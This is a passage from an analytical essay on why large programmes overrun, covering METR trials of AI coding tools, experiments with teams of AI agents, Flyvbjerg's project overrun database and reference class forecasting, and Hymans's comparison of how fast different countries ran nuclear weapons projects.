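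Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers': economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The AI tools were unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the tools' suggestions. A beginner or someone starting a new program might have saved time with the same tools.

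The 19% figure is now out of date, because it applies to tools from the first half of 2025, mainly a code editor running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

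These results probably understate the speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Other developers ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to define. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up materially but that this type of trial had become unreliable.

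Experiments can avoid the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. It randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up over working with no AI is probably larger. But the pilot used only one task, and a computer can measure the result in seconds or minutes, which suits AI well.

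Estimates from surveys are larger. In one by METR (2026), respondents said that AI made them 3 times as fast at the median and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The 2025 trial is a good reason to be wary of such answers, since the developers who took part got even the direction of the effect wrong. METR's staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

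### From one task to a whole job

Faster coding speeds up only part of a researcher's work. METR (2026) uses this formula for the speed-up of the whole job:

U = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

Here β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. If σ is zero, the researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

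If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes three times as fast, the researcher becomes 1.5 times as productive with σ = 0 and twice as productive with σ = 2. The gain is larger with σ = 2 because the researcher can switch to methods that use more code and less of everything else. METR tries a range of values for σ because nobody knows the right one for AI research.

Data from companies suggest that the other work does cause delays. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, the delay moved to code review, where colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision. The study was not a randomised experiment, but it covered whole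 firms, so it could show work queuing at other stages, which a two-hour task is too short to reveal.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents make it possible to test Brooks's law by giving the same task to teams of different sizes and structures. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents who never communicate, agents who debate as equals, agents who report to a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

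| Type of task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Compared with a single agent, the best team raised the success rate in finance from 35% to 63%, while the worst team cut the success rate in Minecraft from 57% to 17%.

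Financial analysis splits into independent parts. One agent can read a company's official filings while another follows news about regulation and a third studies its operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, consist of steps that must be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used computing that the team needed for the task.

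Serial steps seem to be the main reason teams did worse in Minecraft, although the evidence comes from only six sets of tasks (the sixth, command-line work, had mixed results). Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This could also explain the contrast between Minecraft and finance, since the single agent was much better at Minecraft. But the single agent did best of all on the office tasks, which have few steps that depend on one another, and there the best team did slightly better than the single agent and the worst did only 11% worse.

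Communication grew quickly with team size. The researchers fitted a formula in which n agents take 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 turns (rounds of reasoning and response). If the formula holds for larger teams, going from four agents to eight triples the number of turns. The number of pairs of agents rises faster, from 6 to 28, so the agents did not all talk to one another constantly. In a separate test with one to nine agents, teams built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, agents that debated as equals did best with a smaller team.

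A manager who adds agents normally pays for more computing as well, but larger teams in this experiment had to divide the same fixed budget among more members. The experiment therefore tests how to organise a given amount of work, and provides little evidence of how much extra resources would achieve. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

A later experiment, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), let total computing grow as agents joined a team building web applications. The amount of text each agent processed fell until the team had about eight agents, then rose. If the agents work at the same time and at the same speed, a team of about eight should also finish soonest, but this is only a rough guess because the measure excludes time agents spend waiting for each other.

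Neither experiment measured hours directly, and an 81% gain in success rate does not mean finishing 81% sooner. Unlike the new programmers in Brooks's law, a new agent does not need months of training from a busy colleague. But teams of agents, like teams of people, have communication overhead and difficulty dividing up steps that must be done in order.

### What short experiments leave out

Programmes lasting years run into delays that no one could reproduce in a laboratory. Buehler and colleagues mention the railway that Canada promised British Columbia in 1871, with a deadline of 1881. Workers drove the last spike in 1885, after an economic depression and political changes. Montreal's Olympic stadium was due to have a retractable roof for the 1976 Games but didn't get it until 1989, partly because of strikes. Students forecasting when they will finish a thesis don't face comparable disruptions,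 nor do agents with a computing budget of a few thousand words.

Contracts change the incentives too. A student who missed a forecast lost nothing as long as the work met its deadline, but a contractor may bid with a short schedule to win the work and then charge for the delay, or quote a long one to avoid a penalty. The students' overruns of 18% to 84% are therefore not a basis for predicting an accelerator's overrun, even if its planners make the same mental error.

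The result on deadlines applies only partly to programmes that involve physical construction. In the earlier example of a small accelerator, the workshop needs 18 months to make the magnets. Halving the deadline would not halve that time, although it did halve the time students took to finish an hour's work when they had one week instead of two. A shorter deadline might still reduce the weeks that finished drawings spend waiting for a signature, but measuring how much of a programme consists of such waiting would require records of real projects.

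The difference between divisible and serial tasks is more likely to carry over to real programmes, because it depends on the structure of the work rather than on who does it. It is also consistent with critical path analysis and with what happened in the genome project. But real programmes contain both kinds of work, and managers often discover which steps depend on one another only after they have divided the work.

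Researchers also need tasks that people or agents can finish during the study. METR's developers had to break up any task they expected to take more than two hours. This requirement excludes problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, which can delay a programme for decades. Even the average for the theses left out the four students who took longest, because they had no finishing times.

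## Statistics from thousands of projects

Records of finished projects include the strikes, accidents and changes of government that short experiments leave out. The largest collection belongs to Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, and his co-workers. It compares outcomes with forecasts, so it is a better guide to overruns than to durations.

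### What the database contains

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) describes a collection of more than 16,000 projects of 23 types. The researchers took estimates and outcomes from owners' accounts, audit reports and academic studies, and rejected interviews, questionnaires and newspaper articles. They could compare cost overruns like for like for 11,011 projects. Nearly half of these (5,360) are IT projects, 2,086 are roads and only 97 are in aerospace.

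The baseline is the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building. Cost overrun is the actual cost relative to the estimate at that date, excluding inflation. Duration is the time from that date until the project goes into use. For the LHC, this would exclude the decade between the first workshop and the council's vote.

The sample depends on who keeps records and shares them. For the IT data, the researchers approached 367 firms, and 29 agreed to take part. Half of the projects came from these firms, and the researchers obtained the other half from the US government through freedom of information requests. They suspect that organisations with good records also manage their projects better, so typical overruns may be worse than those in the sample. The IT data also leave out cancelled projects.

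The database has since grown to more than 22,000 projects. Half of them met their budget, 8% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, according to the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). So 42% met their budget but finished late, which is about five in six of the projects that stayed within budget. These figures don't show how late they were.

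### Overruns by type of project

Flyvbjerg's published comparison of all 23 types covers only costs. Ten of the types are below.

| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
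| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Some of these samples are small. The 2% for solar power is a single project.

Cost overruns can also be a poor guide to delay. The Olympics are the clearest case, because the host city must be ready for the opening ceremony. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) points out that organisers can't accept a delay to limit costs, as managers of other projects do. Every Games in that study went over budget, but a host city that falls behind normally spends more instead of opening late.

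Schedule figures are easier to find for IT. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists several earlier studies. Three of them, covering 32 to 89 projects each, found average schedule overruns of 22% or 23%, although their average cost overruns ranged from 10% to 67%. In a fourth, 106 software projects at one company took twice as long as planned on average. The gap between cost and schedule overruns is widest among the worst projects. In a sample described in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier), the worst sixth of IT projects cost 200% more than planned on average and took about 70% longer.

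### The fat tail in IT

Most IT projects do fairly well on cost, but a few do terribly. Of the 4,677 projects for which Flyvbjerg and colleagues had both estimated and actual costs, the median project came in on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. In the larger database, 18% of IT projects overran by more than 50%, and their average overrun was 447%, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of the book Flyvbjerg wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner. Since the average overrun for all IT projects was 73%, the other 82% must have averaged roughly 10% under budget.

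A distribution like this has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than a normal curve implies. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fits it well. If x is actual cost divided by estimated cost, then above some starting point x₀ the share of tail projects that exceed x is

(x/x₀)^−(α − 1)

where a smaller α means a fatter tail. For cost, α is 2.3 and the tail starts at twice the estimate. Out of 100 projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about 41 cost more than four times and 16 more than eight times.

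For the 962 projects with schedule data, α is 3.3 and the tail starts at 1.08 times the planned duration. Of every 100 projects that ran more than 8% late, about 24 took more than twice as long as planned, and 5 took more than four times as long. The tail is fat, but much thinner than the one for cost.

The most extreme percentage overruns can come from tiny projects. The largest in the data was on a software customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. But small projects don't explain the whole pattern, because the researchers found similar tails when they split the data by size.

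Their proposed explanation is that a fault in one component spreads to others that depend on it. They tested this with a simulated IT system of 300 components, each meant to cost one unit. About half had no connections, most of the rest affected between one and five others, one affected 25 and one affected 75. In each of 5,000 runs, the simulation gave a randomly chosen component an overrun of up to 280 units and added the same overrun to every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly. An overrun of 30 units adds 10% to the project's cost if it stays in one component, and 760% if it spreads to 75 others. The simulated overruns roughly followed a power law, with an α of 2.5.

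The simulation shows that such a mechanism could produce a fat tail, but not that it did. The researchers took the 280-unit maximum from their own data and, with no evidence on how much a fault weakens as it spreads, assumed that it spreads at full strength.

The mechanism might also explain why delays have a thinner tail than costs, since delays add up in full only along the critical path. If 76 components each need an extra month of repairs, the owner pays for all 76 months. But if separate teams make the repairs at the same time, the project may finish only a month late.

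### Bad forecasts or difficult work?

Flyvbjerg blames overruns on planners who are too optimistic, a form of the planning fallacy, or who deliberately understate costs to win approval. In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked this account, attributing overruns mainly to changes in a project's scope and to the complexity of the work. They also said that his choice of baseline inflated the figures. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, by Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), is a long and heated reply.

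The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a government approves a tunnel at £100 million, signs a contract for £130 million after engineers have worked out the design, and ends up paying £143 million. The overrun is 43% from the decision to build, which is Flyvbjerg's baseline, and 10% from the contract, which Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer. Both are legitimate, since the first tests what politicians knew when they approved the tunnel and the second tests how well the contractor kept to the deal. The earlier baseline is more useful for questions about a whole programme because it covers more of the work.

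Officials may also have already corrected for optimism. The UK Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* put the average rise in British rail estimates at only 7% after including the uplifts and contingency that planners had added. An overrun calculated without these additions would exaggerate how badly informed ministers were.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues have better evidence than Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui on how often transport projects overrun. In their original sample of 258 transport projects, 86% went over budget, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited an Australian report by the Grattan Institute in which only 34% of 542 projects went over budget. But the institute's analysts had dropped 56 projects with especially large overruns, and where early costs were missing, they assumed there had been no early overrun.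 An earlier study by Love found overruns on 55 of 58 Australian projects, even when measured from the contract.

The causes are harder to settle. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes would make estimates too high about as often as too low, so errors that nearly all run in one direction must come from bias. They also cite planners who admitted knowing their budgets were too low. One told interviewers, "You know that the budget is too low", and explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. The interviews are good evidence that some planners mislead, but they can't establish how many do.

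The argument from one-sided errors is weaker. If governments tend to approve the projects that look cheapest, they will pick ones whose estimates happen to be too low, and most approved projects will overrun even if every estimator is honest and unbiased. Half of the IT projects in Flyvbjerg's own data also came in at or under budget, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of universal optimism. In *The C-BA method*, Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues review a related debate between the planning fallacy and the "Hiding Hand", the idea that planners who don't foresee the difficulties start worthwhile projects they would otherwise avoid. They conclude that both occur and that neither explains everything.

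Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that scope changes, geology and bad weather cause overruns. They call bias the root cause because planners know these happen and keep underestimating them. Bias is a reasonable explanation for a missed forecast, but waterlogged ground slows tunnelling whether or not anyone expected it. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's list of causes is therefore more useful for explaining duration, although a low estimate can also cause delay if the money runs out and work has to stop.

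### Measuring new technology

People can easily blame a delay on technical difficulty after the fact, so the most useful studies measure how new a technology is and compare many projects. In 1981 Edward Merrow, Kenneth Phillips and Christopher Myers of the RAND Corporation did this for 44 process plants, which turn raw materials into products such as chemicals and fuels. Their report, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, used regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effect of each of several factors.

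One factor was the share of a plant's cost spent on technology nobody had yet used commercially. Each extra ten percentage points lowered the ratio of estimated to actual cost by about 0.03. For a plant that would otherwise overrun by 18%, spending half the budget on unproven technology would raise the overrun to about 43%. Plants that were more complex or had poorly defined plans also tended to have larger overruns, so the results partly support both sides of the dispute over causes.

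RAND's other main result, which is closer to a measure of duration, is that each new step in the production process cut a plant's output in the second half-year after start-up by almost ten percentage points of its design capacity. A plant with three new steps might be finished on schedule and, a year later, still produce far less than its owners had planned. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the sample was only 44 plants, but new technology clearly caused problems both during and after construction.

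GAO's auditors found a similar pattern in weapons programmes. In their 2007 assessment of 62 programmes, development costs had grown by an average of 32.3% in those that began with immature technologies and 2.6% in those that began with mature ones. GAO counts a technology as mature once engineers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions. Immaturity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a military that accepts unproven technology is often asking for a more ambitious weapon in other ways too. Waiting for mature technology makes the development programme shorter and more predictable, but maturing the technology still takes time before the official start.

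### Reference class forecasting

Planners can use the record of past projects without knowing why those projects were late. Reference class forecasting does this in three steps. In an invented example, a city plans a tram line and its engineers expect construction to take 60 months.

1. The city chooses a reference class of similar finished projects, here ten tram lines.
2. It divides each line's actual duration by the duration planned at approval. In order, the results are 0.95, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.0.
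3. It decides how much risk of lateness to accept and multiplies its own plan by the matching ratio.

A city willing to accept a 50% chance of being late would use the median, 1.25, and forecast 75 months. For a 20% chance, it would use 1.6, which eight of the ten lines did not exceed, and forecast 96 months. The average ratio, 1.46, gives a forecast of about 88 months and suits an agency with many projects.

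The British government requires adjustments of this kind for transport schemes. Its first reference classes, in 2004, covered only costs, and the Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* extended them to schedules and benefits.

One of the first uses of reference class forecasting was for a tram line in Edinburgh, which cost more than forecast. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui treated this as a failure of the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the forecast had allowed a 20% chance of an overrun, and that the tram's planners later went back to conventional estimates. That is fair, but it also means that one project is weak evidence for or against the method. Comparisons across many projects are better evidence. In one such comparison, on construction, Batselier and Vanhoucke found that reference class forecasting was the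 most accurate method for both cost and time.

The method's weak point is the choice of class. Studies that Mariani and colleagues reviewed found that experts' biases can affect the choice, and that the method can perform worse than any of the alternatives when the class is not specific enough. If the Edinburgh planners had chosen only the five fastest lines in the invented example, their median forecast would have been 63 months instead of 75.

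### Building the same thing many times

Solar farms do well in Flyvbjerg's table and nuclear plants do badly. He attributes this to modularity, since a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, while most nuclear plants are largely custom-built. In *Four Ways to Scale Up*, Flyvbjerg (2021) argues that repetition shortens projects because crews apply what they learn from each unit to the next. The savings from such learning can be large. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed for one more aircraft fell by 20% each time total production doubled. At that rate the eighth aircraft takes about half as much labour as the first (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

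Flyvbjerg's main example is a programme he helped to plan, which built 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal from the 1990s. Villages chose from a few standard designs according to the slope of the land. Builders covered 19 districts in the first year or so, then repeated the process in the rest of the 75, finishing years ahead of schedule. Flyvbjerg stresses that the planners finished the designs before construction began. He warns against concurrency, which means starting to build before the design is finished, because it multiplies wrong decisions, though the bomb programme used it and still finished quickly.

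A modular project can also come into use before it is complete. Tesla began building its battery factory in Nevada in late 2014 and started production in part of it in 2015. By the official opening in July 2016, it had built three of 21 planned blocks. Flyvbjerg compares this with the five to seven years that a conventional factory of that size would need before it could operate. The comparison somewhat overstates Tesla's speed, since most of the factory did not yet exist. Early use is also possible only when the parts are useful by themselves, which is true of a battery factory but not of a collider, since a beam cannot circulate until the whole ring is built.

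Shorter projects are exposed to fewer outside shocks. Saïd Business School gives the example of a once-in-a-century pandemic, which has about a 3% chance of striking during a three-year project, such as the expansion of Madrid's metro, and up to a 15% chance during a 15-year one. The evidence that long projects overrun more is mixed. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found that each additional year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk of public IT projects, but the larger IT study in 2022 found no significant difference in cost overruns between short, medium and long projects.

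Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the modular theory on their whole database. Solar, wind, electricity transmission and pipeline projects, which they classed as fully modular, went over budget by 12% on average, against 54% for everything else. The test is weaker than it looks, because nobody has a standard measure of modularity and the four types they chose are also the four with the lowest overruns. Pipelines make up 71% of the modular group, and their average overrun was 14%, almost the same as the 15% for roads, which are in the other group. IT projects make up half of that other group and account for much of its average. The test also covers only costs. Repetition very probably speeds up building, as Wright's aircraft suggest, but these figures can't be used to estimate by how much.

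### How well roads and software stand in for research

When people object that their project is different, Flyvbjerg answers that almost everyone thinks so. For *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun five percentage points larger. The researchers then examined the 59 projects that scored seven or more and found a precedent for every one. One manager had given a ten to the first Czech installation of a standard warehouse package that the company had already installed at nearly 1,000 other sites.

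This warning is useful to people who install warehouse software, but less useful to the engineers of the Manhattan Project, who in 1942 had no earlier plutonium factory to study. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) argues, however, that past overruns can predict future ones as long as the projects are statistically similar, even if they are physically different. That is right in principle, but researchers have to check the similarity against finished projects of the new kind, and for a first attempt there are none.

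The database is a poor match for research programmes in other ways too. It tracks projects from the final investment decision, by which time someone has usually decided that the project can be built. The IT data contain no cancelled projects, so they would omit an effort that was abandoned because the science did not work. Few software projects wait for discoveries, so a power law fitted to software overruns can't be used to estimate the probability that a missing discovery takes 30 years.

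Large research programmes include much ordinary construction. Tunnels, halls and power supplies for a collider are much like those for a railway, and planners can forecast them from the same kind of records. Physicists and engineers planning fusion power plants have begun to forecast whole plants this way. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) acknowledges doubts about whether risk patterns carry over from other industries, but calls reference class forecasting the only practical evidence-based way to correct for optimism.

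In 2004, a Swedish official found a sensible way to use such imperfect comparisons. The government needed to know how much money the nuclear industry should set aside for dismantling its power stations, but Flyvbjerg had no data on nuclear decommissioning. The official proposed using the overruns on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, and raising the estimate as they learned more from the work. The same approach suits a first-of-its-kind research programme, which can have all the usual construction problems as well as those that come from not yet knowing how to build the machine.

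## Countries that pursued the same goal at different speeds

After one country attempts a new kind of programme, others often attempt the same thing. The technical task is much the same for all of them, so it can't by itself explain why one country takes four years and another eighteen. The explanation has to include something that differs between the countries, such as management, money, industry or politics. Enough countries have built atomic bombs and nuclear power stations to make the comparison worthwhile.

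### Seventeen bomb projects

The political scientist Jacques Hymans compared 17 "dedicated" nuclear weapons projects in *The puzzle of declining nuclear weapons project efficiency*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book. In a dedicated project, a country's leaders had decided to build a bomb rather than just keep the option open. He measured the time from that decision to the first successful test (or the first usable weapon, if the country did not test), or until the government gave up.

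| Country | Start | Years | Outcome when Hymans wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | success |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 | success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | success |
| India | 1964 | 10 | success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | success |
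| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | success |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | success |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 | undecided |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | abandoned |

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, compared with three of the ten that began later. Hymans puts the average time to success at about seven years for the earlier projects (the table's figures average 7.6) and about 17 years for the later ones.

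The fall in the success rate is more convincing than the slowdown. If the starting date made no difference, the chance of all six failures falling in the later group would be about 1% (leaving out Iran). The 17-year average comes from just three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. South Africa was faster than five of the seven early countries, so the slowdown among successful projects depends entirely on Pakistan and North Korea.

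Both results also depend on which projects count as dedicated. Hymans mostly used an existing list, whose compilers had classed Yugoslavia's project as exploratory. He thinks they did so because it failed, and he moved it to the dedicated group. If compilers treated other early failures the same way, the perfect record before 1970 is partly an artefact of how they classed projects. Nazi Germany, for example, is in the exploratory group, and counting it as an early failure would raise the 1% to about 4%. Hymans says that other lists show the same basic trends.

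The comparison is evidence against the idea that missing scientific knowledge sets the pace. Most of the basic science became public after 1945, and nearly all the countries that started after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years. Yet none of them matched the three years that the Americans took when the field was new. A lack of unpublished practical skills may still have slowed them.

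### Scientists and their political masters

Hymans's *A theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency and inefficiency* (2012) explains success at two levels. At the project level, success depends on whether a large scientific workforce is well motivated. Good managers supply resources, let the scientists control their own work and appeal to their national pride. Managers who give orders on technical questions and rely on greed and fear destroy the staff's professional commitment.

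The second level is the state. Hymans borrows two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and habits discourage politicians from interfering in technical decisions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, a strongman rules through personal power and officials expect him to interfere. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, adds that the more such a leader wants the bomb, the more likely he is to meddle. On this account, making a programme a political priority can slow it down.

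The statistical support for the second level is modest. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, where three reviewers discussed his book, Hymans corrected the correlation between a country's score on an index of government capacity and its project's performance to −0.57. He calls the index very crude. One of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann, pointed out that the United States scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on it but had the fastest project. The Soviet Union had the second fastest, under Stalin. Hymans answers that Soviet physicists kept their autonomy inside the police state. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who already knows a project succeeded can usually find some autonomy in it.

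### China under Nie Rongzhen

Although China was poor and diplomatically isolated, it tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, nine years after it began and three years ahead of its original target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project. Nie liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant," and he valued expertise above political reliability.

The three years mattered a great deal because in 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, a decade of political purges in which many scientists ended up on farms. Hymans thinks that a project still unfinished in 1966 would probably have remained unfinished in 1976. China's nuclear submarine project, which ran at about the same time, got caught in the upheaval.

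Comparing two projects in one country is more informative than comparing China with France, because the government and the level of industry are the same. But political interference was evidently not the only obstacle. Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, noted that China's submarine-launched missile took nearly two more decades even after Mao, when scientists had stronger institutions and easier access to foreign technology.

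Kampani also argued that politicians interfered more in Mao's bomb project than in Iraq's, yet China succeeded. Hymans replied that China's leadership was divided, and that the project made exceptional progress when President Liu Shaoqi's faction, which favoured orderly administration, was ahead and ran into trouble when Mao's faction was ahead. If he has the timing right, this is some of his best evidence, because the pace changed while the country and the goal stayed the same. But it supports his claims about management better than his claims about institutions. Based on China's institutions alone, his theory would have predicted a slow or failed project, so he has to credit an exceptional general for the result.

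### What went wrong in Iraq

Iraq's nuclear weapons project began after Israel bombed an unfinished reactor there in June 1981. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Hymans describes a promising start under the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom Saddam Hussein released from house arrest to lead it. Then Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. He made scientists compete and repeat one another's work, and he demanded changes of technical direction that wasted their earlier work. In 1987 he asked the head of one team how long a first working machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but said one out of fear, and Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, an expensive part cracked on its first test. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars over nearly ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

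Hymans uses the billion dollars Iraq spent to argue that money was not the problem. But American prices rose about sixfold between 1945 and the mid-1980s, so in real terms Iraq spent less than a tenth of what the Manhattan Project had. It also lacked comparable industry to draw on.

The timing also fits poorly with Hymans's argument. According to Kampani, Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames Jafar's own authoritarian style, a shortage of skilled staff and weak industry. He also asks why the same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons.

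Later archival research and interviews by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer support Kampani on the early years. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), she found that nuclear scientists in Iraq and Libya mostly ran the programmes without interference from the top. In 1985 the Iraqi scientists promised Saddam an unspecified major breakthrough by 1990. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date, and when they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed an agency that Kamel led. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge, so Kamel's appointment was partly a result of the failure that Hymans uses him to explain.

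Braut-Hegghammer even finds some progress under Kamel, who ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment abroad. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, concluded in 1997 that Iraq could not have had one before 1994. Hymans thinks even that date is too early. He argues that Saddam had already lost faith in the project, and that imagining history without the invasion requires changing too many other things to be useful.

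The dispute affects the success rate more than the durations. If Iraq had built a bomb in 1995, it would have taken 13 years. The later group would then have had four successes instead of three, and those successes would have averaged about 16 years.

### Libya and the problem of supervision

Libya bought equipment and designs from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology. When it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its crates. Hymans cites this as evidence that a badly run state can't use what it buys. Braut-Hegghammer gives a more practical explanation, that staff left some equipment unopened because they feared the unstable electricity supply would break it. Libya also had too few trained scientists, and some did not turn up for work. *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons*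 (Good Authority, 2016), Braut-Hegghammer's summary of her findings, mentions long commutes and second jobs.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both blame weak states, but their explanations imply nearly opposite advice for managers. Hymans argues that leaders interfere too much, while Braut-Hegghammer argues that they can't tell what is going on because they have weakened the institutions that could plan a project and check its progress. Saddam knew that his scientists were not telling him everything, but he had no one able to audit them.

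An earlier case in Argentina shows the danger of too little supervision. President Juan Perón gave the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter a secret island laboratory to produce controlled fusion. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had succeeded, but Richter had misread his own experiment. Autonomy therefore helps only if someone can tell competent scientists from incompetent ones. Nie's success is consistent with both accounts, since the experts he protected were competent.

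In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book, Mark Hibbs (2013) draws a simpler lesson from the cases, that a project is more likely to fail if nobody organises it to achieve specific, realistic results. He distinguishes this from the book's "far more ambitious thesis" about project efficiency in general. The evidence from Iraq fits his version well, given the unspecified breakthrough of 1985 and the 45-day deadline of 1987.

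### Other reasons the later projects struggled

Many analysts attribute the slowdown in nuclear weapons programmes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, with its inspections and export controls. Hymans replies that the controls were weak until the early 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began. The IAEA and Western intelligence services did not know about Iraq's large project until 1991.

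This answers the claim that inspectors stopped these projects, but hiding from inspectors may still have slowed them down. Narang (2017) argues in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* that a country's chance of success depends on its strategy, such as "sprinting" or "hiding". The United States and the Soviet Union could sprint because they were too powerful for anyone to stop, according to *Seeking the Bomb*, the Arms Control Association's review of his later book. Iraq had to hide, and Saddam's ban on foreign help, which Kamel later broke, suggests that secrecy slowed the project.

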